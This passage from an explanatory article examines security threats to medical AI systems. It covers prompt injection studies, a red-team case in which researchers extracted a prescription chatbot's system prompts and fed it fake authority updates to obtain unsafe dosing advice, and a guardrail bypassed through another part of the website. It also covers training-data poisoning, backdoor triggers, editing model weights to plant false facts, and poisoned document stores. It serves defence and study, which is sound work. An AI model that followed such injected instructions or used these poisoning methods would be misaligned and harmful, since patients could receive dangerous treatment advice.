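The comparison is less reassuring when a hospital publishes a model for anyone to download. The hospital's database may be well protected, but strangers can query the model without logging in, and with no query limit or record of their queries. The hospital can't recall the copies if someone later finds a better attack. Criminals can also combine the two methods. A gang with stolen emergency records could test them against a published cancer model and pick a few patients to blackmail over a diagnosis that the stolen records don't contain.

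Knolle and colleagues recommend measuring the risk for individual patients as well as the average risk. A hospital that publishes a model has to do this before release, paying particular attention to patients with rare conditions. If some patients are highly exposed, the hospital can retrain the model with differential privacy or require a login to use it.

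## Prompt injection: attacks written as ordinary text

Prompt injection requires only a piece of text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions, whereas probing a model for its training data usually requires part of a patient's record or a great many queries. In a medical system, prompt injection may produce a dangerous recommendation, a leaked record or a misleading note to a doctor. The text can arrive through a valid login and an encrypted connection, so it can pass a firewall and a password check.

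### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

SQL injection, the database attack that web application firewalls screen for, superficially resembles prompt injection. It works when a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, for example in a patient-number field.

Programmers can fix this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. Because the command is already set, the database treats everything in the blank as a patient number and finds no match.

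A language model has no such blank. The operator's instructions, such as to explain lab results but never change a dose, reach it in the same sequence of tokens as the retrieved passages and the patient's message. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. He warns security staff that comparing the two attacks is therefore dangerous.

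Developers can label some of the text as data, or train a model to give priority to the operator's instructions. Both can make an attack less likely to work, but neither guarantees that it will fail, as a parameterised query does with SQL injection. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. His view is based on how today's models work, and it might not hold for a different kind of model.

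He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions can trick into acting for them. An orchestrator that can open every patient's record is one such deputy. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A company should therefore expect some attacks to succeed, and should consider not using a language model where it can't accept the remaining risk.

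SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins pushed developers towards safer defaults. He fears that as companies add language models to most of their software, prompt injection will follow the same course.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the chat as a user. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of someone who tells a poorly secured hospital system to ignore its rules and list every patient with HIV. The article distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards by other means, such as presenting a forbidden request as fiction. An attacker can use both in one conversation.

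In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the system will later read it, such as a document, an image or a web page, and an innocent user triggers it. Suppose a cancer patient asks an assistant to explain her scan, and the image contains an instruction to report no tumour, written too faintly for her to notice. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) lists images, file metadata and invisible characters among the possible hiding places. An attacker who can change a system's document store could reach many patients at once.

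Direct and indirect prompt injection need different defences. A direct attacker has an account, which the company can watch, slow down or close. They also see every reply, so they can keep rewording the attack until it works. An indirect attacker needs no account, and the login check doesn't stop the attack because the person logged in is an innocent patient. But the attacker often can't see the reply, so they have to guess what will work.

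### Attacks on simulated consultations

The best-known measurement of prompt injection in medicine comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a 2025 study by Lee, Jun and colleagues in JAMA Network Open. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a problem, asks for treatment and then asks whether the treatment is safe. They ran each scenario three times with an attack and three times without on each of three small commercial models, producing 108 dialogues with an attack and 108 without.

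In the attacked dialogues, a program added hidden text to the patient's request for treatment. Some of this text used details of the patient's case to make an unsuitable product seem reasonable, such as red ginseng for someone with rectal bleeding. In the more dangerous scenarios, the text cited invented studies or guidelines. One of these recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

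The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked dialogues, the unsafe recommendation persisted after the patient asked about safety. In October 2025, the researchers also tested the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, this time adding the hidden text to the patient's first message.

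| Model | Scenarios | Unsafe recommendation | Still present after the safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All 12 | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | All 12 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | All 12 | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Thalidomide only | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thalidomide only | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Thalidomide only | 4 of 5 | Not tested |

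Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, while the newer and more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended it in four runs out of five. The researchers had refined the attack between the two tests, so the results don't show that the newer model was weaker. Five runs is also a very small sample. A model that followed the attack only 55% of the time would have a 5% chance of following it in all five.

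The overall success rate of 94.4% combines attacks that would do very different amounts of harm. All 45 attacks that aimed to promote red ginseng succeeded. For "extremely high harm" scenarios, the paper gives a success rate of 91.7%, based on 36 dialogues, but its list puts five scenarios in that group, which makes 45 dialogues. The paper seems to have swapped the figures for the two highest harm levels. The correct rate is probably 93.3%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

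Lee and colleagues imagined a malicious browser extension that changes a patient's message before it leaves her computer. TLS can't detect this, because the change happens before encryption. But such an extension could often rewrite the chatbot's reply on her screen as well, without manipulating the model. The results are more worrying for documents and web pages, where the attacker controls only some of the text that the model reads, although the experiment did not test attacks through them.

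OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all six models, so these percentages may not hold for the assistants patients use now. Newer medical results exist for open models, which anyone can download. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) found in October that one added passage changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice in 29% of cases with Qwen3.8-27B and 52% with the older Llama 3.3. These rates are lower than 94.4%, but the tests differ too much to show that models have improved. The added passages argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer to an exam question, which may be harder to make convincing than a treatment the attacker picks.

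### The Utah prescription pilot

A manipulated answer is more dangerous when the system can act on it. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system help renew prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The state waived some of its rules for a 12-month trial with Doctronic, a New York start-up that also runs a telehealth clinic and a public medical chatbot.

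Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient confirms that she is in Utah and sends a selfie and photo ID. The system lists her medications, and a chatbot asks about her symptoms, other drugs and any changes in her medical history. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs such as opioids.

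Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI systems, began examining Doctronic's public chatbot three days after the announcement. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, published on 3 March, describes how its researchers obtained about 60 pages of the chatbot's system prompts and then gave it fake updates from medical authorities that don't exist. The chatbot then repeated false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and tripled the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller.

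Mindgard sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January. Doctronic's support system closed the case two days later, and closed it again after Mindgard replied that the flaws remained. Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard told Axios that systems like this were among the easiest things he had broken in his career (Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*).

The attack had different consequences at different points in the service:

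| What an attacker might change | Did Mindgard change it? | What stands between the change and a patient |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Yes | The reader's own judgement, and filters on the chat |
| The referral note to a doctor | Yes | A doctor who questions the note |
| A prescription | It did not try | Program code and, so far, a doctor's approval |

The changed conversation mostly affects the person who changed it, although someone else in the household might later read and trust it. The referral note matters more, because a doctor in a hurry might accept what it says. When a patient asks to see one of Doctronic's doctors, the chatbot writes a summary of the case and sends it to the doctor before the video call. Mindgard got the tripled dose into such a note, where it looked like the system's recommendation rather than a patient's request. The attack would probably fail for OxyContin,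 which according to Mindgard US doctors can't prescribe without seeing the patient in person, but the same method might work with a less restricted drug.

Doctronic and Mindgard disagree about how long the effect lasts. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said that Mindgard manipulated a single session and changed nothing for other users. Mindgard agrees that it did not alter the chatbot's underlying knowledge. But it reports that Doctronic stored the note and added it to the same user's later chats as medical history, even if the user had deleted the original conversation. Both accounts can be true, since a stored note could affect one patient's later chats without affecting anyone else's.

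Pavelle's main reply was that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, he says, "I can convince a chatbot to say that red is green ..." He explains that the Utah version gets the patient's medication list from her records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. If an attacker manipulates the chatbot into offering a triple dose of a drug that isn't on the list, the rest of the program can't act on the offer.

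This is a good defence in principle, and David C also recommends using ordinary code to limit what a model's output can do. It makes it very unlikely that someone could talk the Utah system into prescribing unlimited oxycodone, as Reddit users imagined. But the description comes from the company, and Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his team could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

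Fixed rules also can't fully decide whether to renew a prescription. Code can check that warfarin is on the list and that the dose matches the record, but the system still has to decide from the conversation whether the patient should keep taking it. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A manipulated model might approve a renewal it should have sent to a doctor.

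A patient who wants that renewal can lie about her symptoms, as she could to a human doctor, so direct injection adds little risk here. Indirect injection could add more. Mindgard did not test planting text in a patient's records, but if such text made the model ignore her bleeding, she could receive a harmful renewal after answering every question honestly.

Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains conventional security requirements. Doctronic must keep test systems separate from live ones and check the integrity of its software and information. An integrity check can reveal that an intruder has replaced a program file, but it does not detect a user manipulating an unaltered program through the chat.

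### What happened after Mindgard's report

On 20 April, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day, pointing out in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

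That approval is currently the strongest protection against a manipulated renewal, and the plan is to relax it. According to the state's letter, in the second phase doctors will review prescriptions soon after the system issues them, and in the third they will review only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. A 10% sample would miss nine out of ten manipulated renewals, and even a complete review might come after the patient has collected the drug.

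About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce responded to Mindgard's findings on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It reported no serious safety incidents and said the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". That may well be true, but it doesn't address people who attack the system. The page also says hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation, which is more relevant to criminals.

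Doctronic's results for the first five months have the same limitation. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a second doctor looked at the disputed cases, at least one of the two supported renewal in 97%. These figures come from a small number of ordinary requests, so they are evidence about routine medical judgement, not resistance to attack.

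The system refused or referred the other 28% of cases, and the doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would reduce delays for honest patients, but caution also protects against manipulation, because a request that goes to a doctor no longer depends on the model alone. The company should therefore repeat its security tests after any such change.

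In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah has since started an independent evaluation, removed one drug from the list and tightened its requirements for patients' records, according to its *Healthcare AI* slides for the board. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

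### Guardrails and trained resistance

Doctronic also has a guardrail, a second AI layer it calls a "guardian" that monitors conversations and can step in when something seems unsafe. Mindgard found that the public chatbot shut down some harmful conversations, but that users could get back into them through another part of the website. The guardrail had correctly detected the danger, but an ordinary programming fault let users bypass it.

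Other guardrails fail because they check for the wrong thing. Sakib and colleagues tested seven existing defences on 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. They added a passage arguing for a wrong answer to the end of each case, and counted how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's choice. Two of the eight kinds of passage contained orders to the model, and six used persuasion, such as a fake note from a team of specialists.

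This table gives the average success rate of the attacks against a single model with no defence, with five of the existing defences, and with the researchers' own:

| Defence | How it works | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model that the data may try to change its task | 20.1% | 51.0% |
| Delimiters | Mark where the data begin and end | 30.3% | 53.6% |
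| PromptGuard 2 | A small model looks for attacks, and the system gives no answer if it finds one | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | A second model finds injected text and removes it | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | A version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in data | Not applicable | 48.9% |
| Checking clinical claims | Removes medical judgements that the patient's findings don't support | 4.1% | 5.6% |

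PromptGuard 2 stopped every passage that gave orders but had no effect on the six kinds of persuasive passage. With Qwen, it cut the success rate of the most effective order from 79.5% to zero, but the fake specialists' note succeeded 36.9% of the time with or without it. The note contains no command for a detector to find, and real medical records contain many similar sentences.

A guardrail that withholds answers when it detects suspicious text also creates a new vulnerability, because anyone who can add such text to a patient's record could stop the assistant from answering questions about her. An attack on the record's integrity then becomes an attack on the assistant's availability.

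Training the model to resist did not work much better. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, cut the success rate of the strongest order from 99.6% to 61.8%, but several persuasive passages worked more often against it than against ordinary Llama. Without an attack, it answered 76.5% of questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for ordinary Llama. This is only one trained model, built on a fairly old one, so it is weak evidence about what larger companies can achieve through training.

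In tests of two systems by Sakib and colleagues, AI agents that discussed a case before deciding did not reliably catch each other's mistakes. When it ran on Qwen, the first system gave the attacker's answer in 26.8% of cases, slightly less often than a single model. When it ran on Llama, it did so in 60.9% of cases, more often than a single model. The second system gave the attacker's answer in 21.7% of cases when it ran on Qwen. Discussion helps when agents make different mistakes, but here they all read the same planted passage. These results may not apply to Amazon's health assistant, which also uses several agents but gives them separate jobs.

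### Checking the clinical claims

After Qwen or Llama had followed a planted passage, the researchers showed the model the passage again and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The models rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these cases. They had enough medical knowledge to recognise the bad advice but did not apply it while answering the main question. The researchers based their own defence on this result.

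The defence therefore makes this check a separate step, after the system has given its first answer:

1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model looks for any judgement that supports the system's answer. If there is none, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgement with the findings and with its medical knowledge, and ignores any claim about who made the judgement.
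4. The program deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

In one case, a newborn exposed to HIV needed zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. The system followed a planted claim that experts recommended only reassurance. The check removed the claim because nothing in the baby's findings supported it, and the system recommended zidovudine again.

The first step has to separate findings from judgements. Otherwise, the planted text is counted as part of the evidence for its own claims, and the success rate of the fake specialists' note rises from 10% to between 33% and 40%.

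The defence lowered the attacks' average success rate on the exam questions to between 4% and 7% across the single models and the multi-agent systems. Accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point, and the extra computing cost about $2 per 1,000 records. The defence was less effective when the system wrote free-text advice based on retrieved documents. In that task, harmful answers from one multi-agent system fell from 154 to 82 out of 582, so about one in seven was still harmful.

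The defence can also delete good advice. When the researchers added a true note pointing to the correct answer, one system's accuracy on the exam questions rose from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence. On much harder questions, the true notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut that to 52%. The checking model keeps only judgements it can confirm, so it is most likely to discard a specialist's opinion when the patient needs it most, as with a rare disease.

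### Attackers who adapt

Defences usually appear most effective against attackers who know nothing about them. Sakib and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed at each step of their defence, for example by presenting a recommendation as if it were a finding. These attacks succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% without the defence.

Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could keep trying. The researchers had an AI model reword the planted passage up to five times, given the system's latest answer each time. The attack produced the intended answer in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence, and in 54% to 84% without it. The defence prevented many attacks, but a failure rate of around 30% would be unacceptable for a system that acts on its own answers.

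Much of this increase may come from repetition rather than clever rewording. If each of six attempts had an independent 6% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 31% of cases. Real attempts on the same case aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that noticing repeated attempts could help a company a lot. David C recommends logging enough to detect failed attempts, since attackers usually have to refine their text. A clinic could lock an account after several suspicious renewal requests. This works best against direct attackers, although someone planting documents could rehearse on their own account first.

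Checking clinical claims also depends on the patient's recorded findings being correct. If someone changes her potassium level in the record from 6.1 to 4.1, advice that she has nothing to worry about will pass the check.

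## Tampering with training data, model files and medical images

A false potassium reading misleads both the model and the program that checks its answer, but it affects only one patient. Attackers can reach many patients at once by tampering with the data a model learns from, the file that holds the model, or the documents it looks up. They can also alter a scan or a heart trace just before the model reads it. Each attack needs different access, and different standard controls help against it:

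| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Effect | Standard controls that help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A public web page, or a job that involves adding data | False claims or hidden behaviour in every copy of the model | Least privilege, and logs of who added what |
| Stored model file | Permission to change the file, or to publish a copy that others download | False facts of the attacker's choice, for every patient | Digital signatures and least privilege |
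| Documents the model looks up | Permission to add or edit documents | Wrong answers to the questions that retrieve them | Least privilege, logs and backups |
| Image or signal | The ability to upload an image or intercept one | Usually one wrong result | Encryption in transit and signed images |

### False articles in the training text

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore try to poison the training data without getting past a firewall or a login check.

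Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated a data-poisoning attack in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US patient-safety agency, they implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, a public collection that includes medical papers. According to Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

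The increase is modest. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, gives a p-value of 0.038. If the poisoning had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one experiment in 26. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. But $5 is a tiny budget, and a real attacker could publish far more than 2,000 articles. NYU Langone, where the team works, describes how an attacker could hide fake articles in a web page's code, where visitors would not see them but software that collects training text might still pick them up.

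The poisoned models were also hard to detect. TechSpot reports that they did about as well as clean models on all five medical benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. A model that repeats false claims about vaccines can still answer questions about fractures. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that poisoned versions of GPT-4o also scored close to clean ones on standard medical tests. A hospital that tests a model only with exam questions could therefore buy a poisoned one without knowing it. Neither better instructions nor further training on examples of good answers repaired Alber's models.

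Checking the answers worked better. Alber and colleagues used a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the claimed relationship in the graph. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. At those rates, it would miss 81 of every 1,000 harmful passages and wrongly flag about 211 harmless ones. Harmful passages are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

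This check works on any model and doesn't require knowing how the model went wrong. But it can only confirm what the graph contains, so it may flag correct advice about a new drug. The hospital also has to protect the graph, because an attacker who can edit it can make a false claim pass.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system, however large its training dataset. If this is right, a hospital can't protect itself from poisoning by collecting more data. Most of the experiments behind the figure did not involve medical systems.

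Abtahi and colleagues cite five studies for the number. Four date from 2018 to 2023. According to the review's table, these were mainly laboratory tests on ordinary text, simulated human feedback and everyday photographs, with "some medical imaging datasets". The claim that dataset size doesn't matter rests largely on the fifth study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

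Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish while their other output stayed normal.

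The larger models read far more clean text, so the same 250 documents made up a much smaller share of their training data. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total:

| Model size | Training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
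| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

The success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. For the largest model, 250 are enough, whereas an attack that depended on share would need more than 5,000. A fixed number of poisoned files also gets harder to find as the dataset grows. Suppose someone hides 250 poisoned images in a hospital's training set and a reviewer checks 1,000 images at random. The reviewer will almost certainly see at least one poisoned image in a set of 10,000, but the chance falls to 22% in a set of a million and 2.5% in a set of ten million. Even then, the reviewer has to recognise that something is wrong with the image.

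The lower end of Abtahi's range conflicts with this experiment, in which 100 documents were too few. The review's table also lists a success rate of 60% to 80% for 250 to 500 samples in models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights. The review attributes this rate to a 2023 study, but the model sizes and sample counts match those of Souly and colleagues. In that experiment, they measured how garbled the text became, not how often the attack succeeded. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack on a medical system would work.

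It's uncertain whether the result extends to dangerous medical advice. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues found some support in smaller experiments, where the number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned one (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests. But more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

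Dilution may also matter more for ordinary medical errors than for artificial triggers. An artificial trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so no clean example contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas every accurate article about vaccines contradicts a false claim about them. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 250 poisoned images, among a million, that make a model miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The trigger there is membership of the group, and the clean data may contain thousands of correctly labelled scans from the same group, so the attacker might need many more than 250 images to outweigh them.

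Attackers also have to get the poisoned examples into the training data, which Anthropic considers their main obstacle. An attacker who was sure a developer would use a poisoned page could already make that page longer. Hospital data is harder to reach than the web, but radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators add to it every day. A login check won't stop a technician who poisons the data while doing her normal work, although a log may later show which images she added.

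Outsiders might also be able to tamper with training data without a hospital login. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scheme in which 200 to 500 people are paid to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. AI note-taking software records the visits, and the hospital later trains its models on the notes. The researchers estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000 and say they have low confidence in the scenario. An ordinary criminal would struggle to earn that money back, and hundreds of accomplices would have to keep the secret.

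### Searching for backdoors

Developers can look for poisoned images before they release a model. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested a tool that does this by examining activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an image. Images with a trigger often produce different activations from ordinary images with the same label.

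The tool combines two older methods. Activation clustering divides the images that share a label into two groups and flags the smaller group if it makes up no more than 35% of the total. Spectral analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most and gives a higher score to images farther from the average.

Tamang added a small white square to some training images and changed their labels to one the attacker wanted. The tests used 4,708 chest X-rays and 50,000 everyday photos, with five training runs at each level of poisoning:

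| Images | Share poisoned | How often the backdoor worked | Poisoned images that clustering caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Everyday photos | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| Everyday photos | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Everyday photos | 10% | 97.2% | 0% |

One per cent of the X-rays is about 47 images. This result is better evidence than Abtahi's table that a few samples can plant a backdoor in a medical imaging model, at least when the dataset is small and the trigger is obvious. Accuracy on normal X-rays barely changed at 1% and 5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the backdoor.

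In the last row, the detector missed every poisoned photo even though the backdoor worked almost every time. Tamang suggests the 35% limit is the probable cause. The attacker gave all 5,000 poisoned photos one label that already had 5,000 genuine photos, so the poisoned and genuine photos each made up half of that label, and neither group was small enough to flag.

Spectral analysis did little better than guessing on the same photos (an AUC of 0.545). Tamang does not explain why, but it may be because the method scores images by their distance from the average. If half the images are poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both get similar scores. Across all six tests, the method generally did worse as the share of poisoned images under the attacker's label approached half.

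This weakness could matter for rare diseases. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned scans to a label with 200 genuine ones, the poisoned scans make up 56% of that label, even if the whole dataset contains a million scans. The clustering rule would then probably flag nothing.

The tool also raised some false alarms when no images were poisoned. Clustering flagged none of the X-rays in any run. It flagged none of the everyday photos in three runs, but flagged 1,731 (3.46%) and 1,499 (3.00%) in the other two. A developer would have to review those photos by hand or throw them away.

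Tamang did not test the tool against attackers who try to evade detection, and the X-rays were only 28 pixels wide, far smaller than a clinical scan. The tool also needs the complete training set and the model's internal activations. A hospital that rents a model has neither, so it depends on the developer to run the tool.

### Changing the model file

An attacker who can change a model file doesn't need to influence the model's training. Chang and colleagues considered changing the file generally out of reach for cybercriminals, but hospitals and researchers often download models from public repositories, fine-tune them and upload the results for others. An attacker could publish an altered model in such a repository without breaking into a hospital.

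In the 2024 paper *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false medical facts into a model by changing about 1.1% of its weights. One altered model gave the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) as 8,000 milligrams, twice the real limit. Another described aspirin as generally safe for children recovering from flu, although it can cause a rare and potentially fatal illness in them.

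The method works because some layers of a language model act a little like a lookup table. Suppose a tiny layer has two weights, 5 and 2. The input for aspirin is (1, 0), so the output is 1 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 5, which means "dangerous for children". The input for another drug is (0, 1), so its output is 2. If an attacker changes the first weight to 1, the output for aspirin becomes 1, which means "safe", and the other drug's output stays at 2. In a real model the inputs overlap, so the attacker has to calculate a change that alters one fact and disturbs the rest as little as possible.

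Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false facts. The edited models repeated them even when the researchers reworded the questions. The edits did not change a general measure of how well the models predict text. In a separate test with false statements related to US medical licensing questions, an edited Llama 3 changed its answer to 36% of the questions. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights and are now old, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

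A breast-cancer study from the same year, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared this kind of editing with data poisoning. Editing requires access to the model's weights, while poisoning may require only publishing false text. But an attacker who edits the model can choose exactly which fact to change and test the result before anyone uses the altered model.

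A standard control works well here. Han and colleagues suggest comparing the hash of a downloaded model with the hash of the original, and a digital signature also confirms who released the file. To benefit from signatures, a hospital has to do three things:

- It must check the signature every time a server loads the model, since an intruder may replace the file months after the download.
- It must know which developer's key to trust, or an attacker can sign an altered model with a key of their own.
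- It must sign its own version after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the developer's signature no longer matches.

A signature proves only that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature will still be valid when a hospital downloads the model. An intruder who steals the developer's signing key can also produce a valid signature.

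Data provenance, which covers some of the earlier steps, is a record of where each training item came from, who added it and when, ideally with a hash of each item. If a hospital discovers that a technician poisoned images, it can use the record to find everything she added and every model trained on it. But provenance doesn't prove that an image has the right label. The record of the technician's images would be accurate even if she mislabeled them, because they came from a real scanner, through her own account, on the recorded date.

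Han and colleagues also propose accepting an update only if the model passes automated medical tests. These would catch a clumsy edit, but Alber's poisoned models passed five such tests. A hospital should therefore add questions on topics where mistakes would do the most harm, such as maximum doses and dangerous drug combinations. The tests can still miss a backdoor, because the tester is unlikely to guess the trigger.

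### Planted documents

An attacker can also change a system's answers without touching the model, by adding false medical information to the document store it searches.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, tested this in August 2025 on a store of chest X-rays and their written reports. The attacker in their simulation can't see the model's weights or open the store directly, but can contribute entries through its regular updates. They planted false reports, synthetic X-rays, and pairs in which the image and the report contradicted each other. They then asked two AI models questions about X-rays from two public collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the attack combined false text and images:

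| Document store | LLaVA-Med, IU X-ray | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU X-ray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Clean | 86.7 | 89.8 | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| 15% poisoned | 77.2 | 80.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| 35% poisoned | 71.2 | 73.8 | 66.3 | 68.7 |

A clean store improved accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points. Most of that benefit disappeared at 15% poisoning, and at 35% both models did worse than with no store.

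An administrator ought to notice poisoning on this scale, since 15% of a store of 100,000 entries is 15,000 false ones. Zuo and colleagues write that even a single planted entry can steer an answer, but their main results cover only 15% and 35%. Their experiment measures damage to the whole system, whereas a criminal would more likely want to change the answer to one question, such as which drug to take for a certain condition. To do that, the criminal needs only enough false documents among the passages retrieved for that question. In the tests by Sakib and colleagues, one added passage was often enough.

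Standard controls are better suited to this attack than to data poisoning. A hospital can limit who may add documents, require a second person to approve each one, and log every change. Zuo and colleagues recommend keeping signed provenance records and being able to restore an earlier version of the store immediately. They also suggest screening new entries for synthetic images and for reports that contradict their images, although they did not test these defences.

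A false claim is also much easier to remove from a document store than from a model's weights. If a pharmacist finds a false dosing guideline in the store, the hospital deletes it and the next patient gets an answer without it. The developer may have to retrain the model if the claim is in its weights. A hospital that wants to correct its assistant quickly therefore has a reason to keep drug doses in a controlled document store, where it can check and replace them.

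### Altered images and scans

An attacker can also change the images a model receives once it is in use. Researchers have known since the 2010s that invisible changes can fool an image model, and Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2019 that medical models were vulnerable too.

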